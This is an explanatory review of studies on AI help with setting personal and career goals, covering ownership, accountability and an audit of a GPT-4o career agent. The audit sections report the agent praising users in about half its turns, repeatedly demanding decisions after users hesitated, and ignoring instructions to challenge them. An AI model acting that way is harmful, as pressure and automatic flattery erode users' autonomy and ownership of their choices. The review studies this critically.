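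Research on AI-assisted writing suggests that this control matters. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Fiona Draxler and colleagues, 2024), which Chi and colleagues cite, found that people often did not feel they owned AI-generated text, but also did not publicly credit the AI. The loss of ownership was small (*d* of about 0.21), and people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. The loss for goals was more than six times as large, perhaps because a goal is more personal than most text, as Chi and colleagues argue, or because the people who received goals had no influence over them.

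Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel found in 2025 that writing with AI lowered ownership, and that longer, more detailed prompts could raise it again. That second finding may not apply to the goal experiment, even though GPT-5.2 had at least 100 words from each participant to work from. People write long prompts to shape the result, but these participants were writing a reflection. They wrote it before the researchers had assigned them to a group, and the questions did not mention goals. Ruth described her year because she wanted a goal, so her description was closer to a prompt than to the participants' reflections.

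The AI also gave participants no reasons for its goals, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.2 to return three goals and nothing else. The goals resembled the curt orders in the 1988 experiments by Latham, Erez and Locke, where adding a reason accounted for most of the difference. A sentence of explanation for each goal might have reduced the loss of commitment, and this would be easy to test.

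Chi and colleagues overlook this possibility when they write that goal-setting theory rests on an implicit assumption that people set their own goals. Much of the evidence for that theory comes from assigned goals, such as the loading target for the logging trucks. Personal goals may be different, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its trucks are loaded, while nobody but Ruth has much claim to decide what she does with her evenings. The experiment is consistent with that view, but it didn't compare personal goals with work goals.

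### The wrong author or the wrong goal

Chi and colleagues gave both groups the same writing task so that any later difference would come from who wrote the goals, not from how much people had reflected. This made the reflections comparable, but people who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves, while GPT-5.2 had only a short text about the past year.

That text was also about the past. Ruth might have filled it with complaints about overtime, because overtime had taken up most of her year. An AI could then reasonably propose that she leave work by six three days a week, when she actually wanted to play the piano again. She would feel little ownership of that goal and do little about it. This would happen because the guess was wrong, and a wrong guess by her sister would have had the same result.

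The instructions to GPT-5.2 made wrong guesses more likely. Its three goals had to come from clearly different areas of life or have different themes, and it had to avoid medical and legal matters. People who wrote their own goals could choose any area, so someone whose year had centered on a divorce or a chronic illness could write all three goals about it. The AI had to avoid that subject and find three others.

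The importance ratings fit this explanation well, because they measured whether a goal reflected what participants truly wanted. If the AI's goals suited people less well, participants were right to rate them lower, and the assistant should ask more questions before it proposes a goal. If having an AI write the goal weakens motivation in itself, the assistant should instead leave the writing to the user.

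Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of quality covered only the SMART criteria, and that an AI might have no advantage if judges scored how well the goals suited the person. They also expect that assistants with access to a user's history and values could narrow the gap in ownership. But their results don't show, as they claim, that the loss of ownership is largest when the AI lacks such knowledge, because GPT-5.2 had the same kind of information about everyone and they didn't compare it with a better-informed AI.

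Knowing that an AI wrote the goals may also have lowered the ownership ratings. People who have just copied out an AI's text may take the question of whether the goals are "mine" literally and answer no. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the AI group rated their own share of the authorship at 36, compared with 95 in the other group. Chi and colleagues reply that the ownership ratings predicted what people did two weeks later, so they can't have been mere politeness or guesswork about what the researchers wanted. This shows that the ratings contained some real information about motivation, but not that the whole two-point gap was real. Literal answers could lower everyone's rating in the AI group by a point and still leave the more motivated people with higher ratings than the rest of the group.

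The figures for action avoid that problem, but people reported their own actions, so the form of a goal could affect how readily they counted something as a step. If Ruth's own goal was to play more, ten minutes at the piano would count. If the AI's goal was four evenings a week, she might play once, feel that she had failed, and report that she had taken no step.

People may also have already been working on some of the goals they wrote themselves. Chi and colleagues excluded people who had made resolutions for 2026, which removes the most obvious cases. But a person can be halfway through a course, or have a gym membership that starts on Monday, without calling it a resolution. Asked for three goals, they would naturally write down things they were going to do anyway. GPT-5.2 could include such plans only if they came up in the reflection. Earlier plans could therefore explain part of the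 17-point difference in action per goal. Asking whether people had already started on each goal would have shown how large that part was.

It is also unclear how much of the result is specific to AI, because no group received goals from a human coach or from a stranger who had read the same reflection. Two earlier results suggest that a human writer might have done little better. When Zhang and colleagues had a person or an AI take decisions away, the source made almost no difference, and in the experiment with advertising slogans, the AI label barely changed how meaningful people found the task. But people might have felt accountable to a coach, which could have made them act on goals they did not regard as their own.

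## Chatbots that help people word their own goals

Participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment either wrote their goals alone or copied out goals that an AI had written. An assistant can also ask questions and point out gaps while the user does the writing. If Ruth typed that she wanted to play the piano more, it could ask how often and by when, and let her work the answers into the goal herself.

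### Five chatbots, one task

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 543 adults in the UK each used a phone app to set a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon, getting a promotion or learning Python. They then wrote an implementation intention, a plan that ties an action to a cue in the form "if this happens, I will do that". One of the app's examples is to pack a swimming bag and head for the pool after getting home from work on a Monday. The cue is supposed to prompt the action so that the person doesn't have to decide each time.

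The researchers registered their predictions in advance and randomly gave each person one of five chatbots, which combined three features in different ways. With guidance, the chatbot took people through the task one step at a time. With suggestions, it offered three examples tailored to what the person had written. With feedback, it checked each answer and asked for anything missing. The table shows roughly how each chatbot would have responded to Ruth.

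| Chatbot | Features | What happens if Ruth types "play the piano more" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | None | It has explained in one long message what makes a good goal. It accepts her answer and asks for a plan. |
| Guided | Guidance | It has shown her a stock example about swimming 100 metres in under two minutes. It accepts her answer and goes on to the next step. |
| Suggesting | Guidance and suggestions | It has shown her three examples about the piano, such as learning one new piece by 1 March. It accepts her answer and goes on. |
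| Feedback | Guidance and feedback | It replies that her goal has no time frame and asks when she wants to achieve it. It goes on only once she has given a date. |
| Full | All three | It shows her the piano examples, asks for the missing date and can propose a few. |

The plain form and the guided chatbot followed a fixed script, and the other three used GPT-4o. The researchers told the feedback chatbot to give no examples and to add nothing new when it summarised a user's goal, so the content stayed the user's own. With the suggesting chatbot, it is less clear whose goal it is, because a user who copies one of the three tailored examples has chosen a goal more than written one.

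### Better plans and weaker intentions

Two coders scored each goal from 0 to 4 for having a clear time frame and a measurable outcome, and each plan from 0 to 4 for having an if-then form, a suitable action, a time and a place. Participants rated their commitment to the goal from 1 to 5 and used a slider to rate how likely they were to carry out their planned action.

| Average score | Plain form | Guided | Suggesting | Feedback | Full |
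|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the goal | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the plan | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Commitment | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

Guidance made goals more specific and plans better, and feedback improved both much further. Adding suggestions to guidance brought no further improvement and may have made plans worse. The researchers tested only for improvement, so their test could not detect a decline. A two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.02 for the drop in plan quality from 2.11 to 1.79, before any correction for multiple tests.

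The scoring accounts for part of the benefit of feedback. The chatbot didn't let people continue until their goal had a date and a measurable outcome, and the coders then gave points for both. The coders also gave no points to plans that lacked the if-then form, so "I will run tomorrow at 6pm" scored zero, although most people would call it a good plan.

Motivation, by contrast, fell. Intention to act dropped from 5.87 with the plain form to 5.22 with the full chatbot (*p* = 0.005, *d* ≈ 0.53). Commitment also appears to have fallen, but the paper reports two different results for it. The main text gives a nonsignificant drop of 0.10 points (*p* = 0.127), while the appendix gives a significant drop of 0.24 (*p* = 0.005). The averages in the table differ by 0.26, so the appendix is probably right. The discussion section treats the reduction as real.

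That drop is a *d* of about 0.41, roughly a third of the loss of commitment that Chi and colleagues found when an AI wrote the goals. The two experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but letting people write their own goals seems to avoid much, though not all, of the loss.

### Lost autonomy or a clearer view of the work

The researchers offer several explanations for the weaker motivation. The more elaborate chatbots may have left people feeling less autonomous, or the questions may have made them realise how much work their goal involved. Ruth, for example, might be keen to play more piano until she has to name the four evenings she would practise. In that case the loss of motivation could be useful, because it is better to drop an unsuitable goal early.

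The trial's other ratings count against this second explanation. People who had just discovered how much work lay ahead should have rated their goals as harder, but people who had used the full chatbot gave lower ratings for difficulty, including the effort and persistence required (3.44 out of 5), than people who had used the plain form (3.75). The five groups did not differ in how attainable they thought their goals were.

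Perhaps they had discovered it and switched to a smaller goal that they cared about less. That would fit the results for the full chatbot, but not for the feedback chatbot. Users of the feedback chatbot rated their goals about as difficult as people with the plain form did (3.71) but were still less committed to them.

Nobody measured autonomy or ownership, so the evidence for the first explanation is indirect. Nearly half of the fall in intention (0.31 of the 0.65 points) already appeared with the guided chatbot, which contained no AI and accepted every answer. If that part of the fall is real, being led through a procedure may discourage people as much as what the language model wrote.

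Users of the full chatbot felt more human contact than users of the plain form, and people who felt more contact tended to be more committed. The researchers estimate that this added sense of contact raised commitment by 0.08 points while everything else about the chatbot lowered it by 0.32, for a net fall of 0.24. But the 0.08 depends on the correlation between contact and commitment, which may arise because people who are excited about a goal warm more to whatever they discuss it with.

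The wording of the question about intention may also have caused some of the fall, because people rated their intention to do the particular action they had just planned. Ruth could say with confidence that she intends to "practise sometime", but she would have to think harder about practising at seven on Tuesday in the living room. A person with an exact plan might therefore give a lower rating and still be more likely to practise. In earlier research, if-then plans generally helped people reach their goals. This trial didn't follow people after the questionnaire, so it can't show whether those with weaker intentions went on to do less.

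### Five weeks of student goals

In *Scaling goal-setting interventions in higher education using a conversational agent* (2025), Martins Van Jaarsveld, Wong and colleagues, led from Delft University of Technology, followed 78 students at a Dutch university for five weeks in 2022. Every Monday, a chatbot asked the students to set an academic goal for the week. From the second week, it first asked how far they had achieved the previous week's goal.

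The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups, which received guidance, feedback on the previous week's goal, both, or neither. The guidance asked for a goal that was specific, measurable, important and planned. Two researchers scored every goal from 0 to 8, and the chatbot, which used no language model, then delivered a prewritten message about the goal's weakest feature.

| Group | Goal quality in week 1 | Goal quality in week 5 |
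|---|---|---|
| Guidance and feedback | 4.53 | 3.74 |
| Guidance only | 3.19 | 2.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.82 | 2.58 |
| Neither | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Martins Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that guidance and feedback work best together. The week 1 scores in the first column weaken that conclusion. Nobody had received feedback by then, so the two guided groups had been treated identically, but their scores already differed by 1.34 points. By week 5 the gap had narrowed to 0.80. The group that got both may have done best because it happened to contain better goal-setters. The result for feedback alone is more convincing, since that group started level with the students who got neither and finished well ahead of them.

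Better goals did not lead to more success. The groups did not differ overall in how fully students said they had achieved their goals (*p* = 0.370), and goal quality had almost no correlation with achievement (*r* = 0.08). A vague goal is easier to declare achieved, which could hide a real benefit, but the groups also reported working about equally hard on their goals (*p* = 0.875). With about 20 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

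The study did not measure ownership or interest. In their comments, four students said the chatbot had made them more motivated to work on their goals, and one wrote that setting goals and looking back at them "made me more responsible". Eight asked for reminders or check-ins between sessions. Students who were good at managing their own studying found the chatbot more useful than the others did (4.03 against 3.35 out of 5), although it was meant to help the others most.

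### A career coach called Leon

The second preregistered trial with a language model had both a follow-up and an AI that spent most of its time on what people wanted. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked employed adults in the UK and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. They randomly divided 517 people into three groups:

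- One group talked to "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon asked about their background, the activities that gave them energy and their priorities, and only then helped them to word their goals. The conversation took 22 minutes on average.
- Another group answered written questions on the same subjects, including whether each goal was something they wanted to do or felt they should do. The app kept them on this questionnaire for at least 20 minutes.
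- The third group typed in their goals with no support.

Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I have made a lot of progress toward my goal" from 1 to 7. The analysis covers the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| | Leon | Questionnaire | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| Self-concordance at the start (−8 to +8) | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.76 |
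| Felt accountability after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 3.18 | 2.90 |

People who talked to Leon reported more progress than people without support (*d* = 0.33, *p* = 0.016), but not significantly more than people who filled in the questionnaire (*d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.540). With groups of this size, the true difference between Leon and the questionnaire could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35.

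Dropouts make the comparison with the questionnaire harder to interpret. Of the 84 people who did not finish the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because of the compulsory 20 minutes. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually patient or determined, and so would tend to make more progress with any kind of support.

The comparison with no support has a different problem, which is that the records contain no written goal for 24 of the 105 people in that group but contain one for every Leon user. Some of Leon's advantage may therefore come from all its users having a written goal. That is a real benefit, but a blank form that required an answer could provide it too.

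Leon's users wrote much more specific goals than the other two groups, averaging 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 with the questionnaire and 0.75 without support. In the five-chatbot experiment, greater specificity had come with weaker commitment. In the Leon trial, the three groups did not differ significantly in commitment, either at the start or two weeks later, so more specific goals are not necessarily less motivating. The five-chatbot researchers had already recommended helping people find a goal that matters to them before making it specific, and Leon did roughly that. But the two trials also used different models, questions and kinds of goal, any of which could explain the different results.

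### Goals that had nothing to do with work

Although the task was to set career goals, 40% of the goals people set with Leon were about something else, most often fitness, money or leisure, compared with 11% with the questionnaire and 13% without support. Schimpf and colleagues had instructed Leon to prioritize the goals users cared about and not to force others on them. Both Leon and the questionnaire asked people what gave them energy, so that question alone can't explain the gap. Leon could follow up on an answer, such as one about the piano, but the questionnaire's items were fixed.

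Among Leon's users, those with at least one goal outside work had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals (2.39 against 1.37), and they made about as much progress. Nobody assigned people to these subgroups, so the difference may come from the people themselves rather than from Leon. The pattern was reversed among people who had no support.

It still contrasts usefully with the AI in Chi and colleagues' experiment, which had to draw its three goals from different areas of life regardless of what the person cared about. Ruth could have gone to Leon to discuss a promotion and left with a plan to play the piano, an idea she had raised herself.

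### How much accountability explains

Schimpf and colleagues expected Leon to work through self-concordance, since a conversation about values might lead people to goals that suited them better, and through felt accountability. They measured felt accountability by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as that the goal-setting system would hold them accountable for reaching their goal.

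Self-concordance did not differ between the groups at the start (*p* = 0.709) or at the follow-up. The researchers point out that everyone had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement. The subtraction in the score could also hide a change. If talking to Leon raised both Ruth's belief in her goal and her guilt about neglecting it by one point, her score would stay the same.

Accountability did differ. Right after the first session, Leon's users felt more accountable than people with the questionnaire (*d* = 0.43) or with no support (*d* = 0.68). The researchers then estimated how much of Leon's effect on progress passed through this feeling:

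- Compared with the questionnaire, Leon raised felt accountability by 0.51 points. Each extra point went with 0.29 points more progress, so this route was worth 0.51 × 0.29, or about 0.15 points. The total difference in progress was only 0.11 points, and it could easily be due to chance.
- Compared with no support, Leon's users made 0.43 points more progress. After the researchers took accountability and self-concordance into account, 0.39 of those points remained, so the two together explained about a tenth of the difference.

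The paper's title says that the AI improved progress through accountability, but this combines results from two separate comparisons. Leon improved progress compared with no support, but accountability explained little in that comparison. Accountability explained more when Leon was compared with the questionnaire, but there Leon did not clearly improve progress.

Self-reporting may also have inflated the link. People rated their own progress in the same app that had made them feel accountable, which gave them a reason to overstate it. Counts of job applications sent or courses finished would be less open to this bias.

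Leon and the questionnaire both guided participants through structured reflection, and a later, unplanned analysis suggested that this explained much of their advantage over no support. This evidence is weak because reflection was measured with a single question about whether participants had gone through a structured reflection, which is close to asking which group they were in. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, much of the benefit comes from thinking about one's goals for 20 minutes, with or without an AI.

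No group had a human coach. A 2022 study by Nicky Terblanche and colleagues did compare a chatbot with human coaches. People in both groups attained their goals to about the same degree, and both groups did better than people who received only written information.

### Whether a machine can hold someone to account

In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify what one did or failed to do. They held that it requires another person's presence, even if only by email. They noted that automatic reminders helped people keep using online health programmes, but that human support helped significantly more.

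The Leon trial is evidence against the strict version of that view. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* is also evidence against it. In this 2014 trial, some users of a weight-loss website also had coaching by phone. The coaching did not significantly increase how accountable people felt, partly, it seems, because people who used only the website already felt moderately accountable. The site had them record their progress every week and sent them friendly, tailored feedback. Many participants dropped out, so a benefit of coaching may have gone undetected.

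People in both trials also knew they were taking part in research, which is a kind of accountability to humans. After two weeks, Leon's users felt barely more accountable than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.09), because the feeling had faded among Leon's users and hardly changed in the other group. People may have noticed that nothing happened when they did no work on their goals. An assistant that actually checked in every week might make the feeling last longer.

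### Conviction or mild pressure

If Ruth practises on Thursday because she doesn't want to tell the assistant that she skipped it, she will make progress, but she is not playing for pleasure. Mohr and colleagues class both guilt and approval-seeking as introjected regulation, a controlled form of motivation. They also warn that changes motivated this way tend not to last once the outside pressure stops.

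*Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction between controlled accountability, which comes from pressure or obligation, and autonomous accountability, in which people themselves want to meet the expectation. Researchers expect the autonomous kind to last longer. Someone who asks a friend to make them go running on Sundays has arranged the pressure to serve their own goal. Ruth could ask for weekly check-ins because she knows she drifts without them.

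The questions in the Leon trial did not separate the two kinds, but most of the other results suggest that any pressure was mild. Just after the first session, Leon's users rated their felt accountability at about 3.95 out of 7, slightly below the neutral midpoint. In comments two weeks later, about 7% of them called the process too pushy or unrealistic, compared with 3% of people without support, while 19% asked for reminders or check-ins. Enthusiasm for the goals, the trial's closest measure of interest, did not differ significantly between the groups.

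At the follow-up, people who felt more accountable tended to have lower self-concordance (*r* = −0.15), as one would expect if some of them were working under pressure to avoid embarrassment. The correlation is small, covers all three groups and was absent at the start, so it can't show that accountability made people's motives worse.

Stronger accountability can have drawbacks. Li, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Dancing in Shackles*, surveyed 294 employees at three points in time and found that those who felt more accountable at work performed their tasks better but were also more emotionally exhausted. They interpret felt accountability as controlled motivation and define it to include the prospect of reward or punishment. Leon could not reward or punish its users, so they had much less to fear than an employee does before an appraisal. The survey also can't establish cause, since employers may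 give the most demanding work to the people they hold most accountable.

Accountability nevertheless helps people get things done. A meta-analysis of 138 experiments, which Schimpf and colleagues cite, found that prompting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (*d* = 0.40), and that it helped more when they reported the results to others. Whether accountability crowds out intrinsic motivation depends on what happens to people's interest afterwards. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of Leon's users that the check-ins were over, wait a few weeks, and then compare how much each half was still doing and how much they enjoyed it. If the users without check-ins stopped, they had been relying on the accountability and had not developed motivation of their own.

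To lighten the pressure, Mohr and colleagues suggest that people help set the expectations and agree to the monitoring in advance. They also suggest holding people accountable for what they do rather than how it turns out, because accountability for outcomes mostly causes distress and lowers effort. For Ruth, the assistant should therefore ask whether she sat down to play this week, not whether the three pieces are ready. It should also ask less often once she is playing regularly. Someone who is struggling may welcome a check-in, but someone doing well may see it as an attempt to control them or a sign that the coach doubts they can manage alone.

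## An AI that pressed people to decide about their careers

An assistant can also pressure people who don't yet have a goal by repeatedly asking them to choose one. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 68,000 prompts, found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. Younger users did this more than older ones. In a trial by Serena Soh, Subigya Nepal and colleagues (2026), an AI instead asked young adults about their careers, and they had to decide.

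### Four days with an agent or a survey

In her dissertation research, Soh studied whether AI agents are a promising way to help many young people choose and pursue a career. She and her colleagues ran the trial twice, first with 165 students in May and June 2025, and then that autumn with a national sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 277 people recruited for the second run, 224 completed it.

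Participants completed four activities over four days. They chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps with dates, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The researchers randomly assigned some to do this in conversation with a GPT-4o agent and others to answer nearly the same questions in a static survey. In the national sample, both groups wrote about 1,400 words on average, so the amount of writing is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

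The trial tests whether talking to an AI while choosing a goal affects how firmly people hold it. All participants chose their own goals, so the trial can't show what happens when an AI supplies one.

Daily surveys suggested that the programme helped people in both groups. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), an audit of the trial's conversations, lists the differences that remained between the groups in the national sample. Positive numbers mean people who talked to the agent scored higher.

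| Outcome | Difference (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring a direction in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making a career commitment | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Breadth of career exploration, one month later | +0.13 |

A β of −0.08 corresponds to a *d* of either −0.08 or about −0.16, depending on how the researchers coded the two groups. Every difference except the last is therefore below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The differences were statistically significant only in the national sample. Comparing only the final scores of 224 people would give a margin of error of about 0.26 standard deviations, so these results depend heavily on how well the analysis accounted for people's earlier answers. However, the commitment scores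 all differ in the same direction.

### Harm or healthy openness

The researchers designed the programme to help people explore careers and then commit to one. By that standard, the survey did slightly better. But four days is a short time to settle on a career. A 25-year-old who stays flexible and is considering a wider range of jobs a month later may eventually choose better than one who settled on the first plausible job. The researchers reported the increases in flexibility and breadth without judging whether they were good for people.

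Other results look more like harm. Doubt is unease about one's plans, which is different from being willing to change them. Identifying with a commitment means feeling that the choice is one's own, so the lower score suggests that people felt slightly less ownership of their choices. People who talked to the agent also ended with less sense of purpose, and their daily mood improved less during the programme. The fall in exploring in depth adds little evidence of harm, because in this research the term usually means examining a choice one has already made, and people who have not settled on anything have less to examine.

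The results for purpose and mood are the best evidence of harm, although uncertainty can be unpleasant and still lead to a better decision. A month is too short to find out who ended up in work they liked.

Soh and colleagues suggest that writing alone gives people a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership than responding to an agent does. They didn't test this directly, because they measured how people felt and not what happened in the conversations. Earlier studies had given more reason to expect the agent to be engaging than to be more effective. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), a one-week experiment with 36 young adults, AI agents made a career exercise more engaging than writing alone, but the exercise's other benefits were about the same. The Leon trial also found no clear advantage for a conversation over a questionnaire.

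### Coding the conversations

Nepal and colleagues analysed all 17,930 messages in the conversations of 185 people, across both versions of the trial, to find out what the agent had done. All four of the trial's researchers worked on this analysis.

They checked each of the agent's turns for nine moves, including open questions, praise, advice and demands for a decision. They counted a turn as a challenge only if it raised a doubt the participant had not already raised. They also rated how sure participants sounded, from 1 to 5. "Maybe something with art, I really don't know" would score 1, and "I'm going to apply to the nursing program in January" would score 5.

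Two people independently coded the same 200 turns. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where both people agreed. To code everything, they used two models that matched those answers at least about as well as the two people had matched each other. For demands to decide, the two people's agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough for researchers or developers to count these demands fairly reliably from a transcript, even though identifying them may seem subjective.

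### What the prompt asked for and what the agent did

The agent was supposed to follow a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The table compares what GPT-4o did with some of the instructions used for the national sample.

| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies were within the limit |
| Finish with a set closing routine | It did so in 98% of sessions |
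| Summarise occasionally | It restated or summarised what people had said in 84% of turns |
| Avoid being overly agreeable or automatically validating everything | It praised or reassured people in 52% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | It challenged people in 1.2% of turns |

The evidence broadly supports Nepal and colleagues' conclusion that the agent followed only rules that someone could check by counting, and none about its manner. But in the student version, two countable rules often weren't met. The prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, yet 39% of its turns asked for two or more separate answers. The prompt also required at least 15 user responses per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number.

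Praising people in half of all turns also doesn't obviously break a rule against validating "everything", and about 40% of that praise was just a brief opening such as "Great". The student version, which had a milder rule, gave praise in 84% of turns, so the firmer wording may have reduced praise somewhat, although the participants were different too. The better evidence that the praise was automatic is that the agent gave it about half the time whether people were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words.

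The failure to challenge people is clearer. Only the second prompt asked for challenges, yet the rate of challenges was about 1% under both. That figure is less certain, because the two human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge (a kappa of 0.34). Their published agreement scores imply that, of the 100 agent turns they coded, each marked about five or six as challenges on average, but they agreed on only about two. A looser definition could therefore make the rate several times higher, though challenges would still be rare.

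Ruth's assistant might never question her plans even if it had instructions to do so gently, and neither she nor the developer would notice from any single reply. Models newer than GPT-4o may follow such instructions better. Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing these instructions with rules that a developer can check, such as allowing one phrase of praise per reply. If a model still doesn't challenge anyone, they suggest giving a second model the sole job of supplying one counterargument per session.

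### When "both" was not accepted

The agent demanded a decision an average of 10.1 times per person in the national sample and 4.8 times among the students. Many of these demands came from the script, which required the agent to get people to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a set of steps. The survey covered the same choices, but it presented each question once and accepted any answer.

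In one conversation, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would be the better way to find a well-paid job. The participant answered that a combination would be. The agent said that made sense, then asked which they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would seek advice, maybe next week.

People answered 1,145 of the agent's demands for a decision, but in 175 of those answers (about 15%) they did not make one. The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then produced a commitment, but the wording was less firm, averaging 3.82 out of 5 compared with about 4.3 for other commitments. One in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. The weaker wording doesn't prove that asking again weakened anyone's commitment, since people who hesitate would probably sound less sure anyway.

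In 45% of its demands for a decision, the AI also praised one of the options. Nepal and colleagues argue that people respond to a conversational machine much as they would to a person, so declining to answer it can feel like letting someone down. Most people went along with the demand, unlike in reactance, where people resist pressure. If Ruth said she might play the piano more or join a choir, and the assistant asked her again to pick one, she might name the piano mainly to move the conversation along.

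### More demands, more doubt

Nepal and colleagues then tested whether any of the agent's habits predicted how people felt after the programme. Among the 107 people with complete data in the national sample, those who had received more demands to decide reported more career doubt (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). Of two people who started with equal doubt, one who received one standard deviation more demands than the other would on average end a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful.

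This was the only one of 32 such associations to remain significant after correction for the number of tests. It also held after adjustment for how many sessions people had completed, how long they had spent and how many messages they had written. Among the students, the association was weaker and not significant (β = 0.10, *p* = 0.40). Nothing the agent did predicted how people in the national sample felt a month later.

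The agent's praise, by contrast, had almost no connection with participants' later doubt (β = 0.04) or commitment (β = 0.01), although the share of its turns that contained praise ranged from 24% to 73% between participants. One possible reason is that praise helps mainly as information, and people learn very little from praise that follows half of all answers, whatever they contain.

This result does not show that flattery in general is harmless. Everyone received at least some praise, so there was no comparison with people who received none. The audit also couldn't measure the more worrying kind of flattery, in which an assistant agrees with a bad plan, because nobody can objectively score a stranger's choice of career.

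### Hesitant people may attract more demands

The agent asked again when people hesitated, so the number of times it demanded a decision was not randomly assigned. Hesitant people are also more likely to end up doubtful, so the demands could predict doubt without causing it.

The researchers found no link between the agent's praise and people's doubt at the end once they accounted for doubt at the start. Without that adjustment, people who received more praise seemed to end with more doubt, because those who were doubtful from the start had drawn more praise from the agent.

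The link between demands and doubt held after the same adjustment, which supports it, but the adjustment covers only the doubt that people reported before the programme. Someone could feel sure about nursing in the first questionnaire but, when asked for three steps with dates, realise they didn't want to retrain. That person would hesitate, receive more demands and finish with more doubt, even if the demands themselves did no harm. The link was indeed weaker when the researchers left out the day of planning those steps (β = 0.13). They calculated that a hidden cause could explain the whole link only if it was fairly strongly associated with both demands and doubt. Hesitation during the conversation might well be such a cause, because it prompts the agent to ask again.

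The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the trial's average result. On average, people who talked to the agent ended only 0.04 or 0.08 standard deviations more doubtful than those who used the survey. If each standard deviation of demands caused a 0.25 standard deviation increase in doubt, people who received one standard deviation fewer than average would have ended about 0.2 less doubtful than the survey group. An agent that rarely asks for decisions might be that helpful, but a simpler explanation is that many of the people who received few demands found it easy to decide.

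The audit's summary emphasises that the agent asked again, but the number of repeated demands was only weakly and not significantly associated with doubt (β = 0.12). Doubt was clearly associated with the total number of demands, most of which the agent made only once. This weakens the case that asking again causes the harm. It also slightly weakens the opposite explanation, that people's hesitation prompted the demands, since hesitation should show up most clearly in repeated demands. However, repeats averaged fewer than two per person, which may be too few to settle the question.

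Even if demands do cause doubt, they can't explain most of the trial's results. People who received more demands made, if anything, slightly more commitments, while the group that talked to the agent made fewer than the survey group. Nepal and colleagues accept that something common to all the conversations must account for the rest. Both of their advance predictions about demands also failed. People who received more demands did not list more career options afterwards, and did not feel significantly more torn by other people's advice.

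Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure a candidate cause, not a proven one. That is fair, although career doubt was an exploratory outcome in the trial and showed the smallest difference of all.

### A limit on asking

Researchers could test whether the demands cause doubt by randomly assigning people to one of two agents. One would ask for each decision once and accept whatever people say, while the other, identical in every other way, would keep asking until it got a choice. Random assignment would divide the hesitant people about equally between the two. If the second group ended up more doubtful, the extra demands, not people's earlier hesitancy, would have to be the cause.

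The researchers would need to compare everyone assigned to one agent with everyone assigned to the other, because comparing people by how many demands they received would bring back the original problem. A third group that used the survey would show whether the limit closes the gap between talking and writing. Questions about ownership and interest would show whether the pressure affects more than doubt.

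The trial's size would depend on what the limit changed. If it cut demands by one standard deviation and the link is entirely causal, about 250 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. If it removed only repeated demands, the effect would probably be smaller and the trial would have to be much larger. A limit could also have a downside, because some people may want a push and would leave without a plan if they were asked only once.

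Nepal and colleagues recommend what they call a decision-demand budget. A developer could enforce it by checking each reply before the user sees it. The assistant would not praise an option while asking someone to choose, and it would save any overall plan for a written summary at the end. It would ask for each decision only once and accept "both", "I'm not sure" or "later" as an answer. If Ruth couldn't choose between the piano and the choir, the assistant would write down both and move on.

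## What developers ask of assistants, and how assistants behave

It is harder to check whether an assistant follows most advice about supporting autonomy than whether it keeps to a limit on asking users for decisions. In the career trial, GPT-4o also mostly ignored instructions about its manner. Developers therefore need to describe behaviour that a reader could recognise in a conversation.

### Six things to look for

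The experiments on wording, choice and AI-written goals point to six such behaviours.

| Behaviour | What Ruth would see |
|---|---|
| Ask what the user wants before proposing anything | The assistant asks what she enjoyed last year before it suggests an aim. |
| Work from the user's draft | She types "play the piano more", and it keeps her words and asks what "more" means to her. |
| Give reasons | It explains that it suggests four evenings because she forgets pieces after a long gap. |
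| Offer options that include doing nothing | It offers four evenings, two evenings, or playing whenever she likes, as she does now. |
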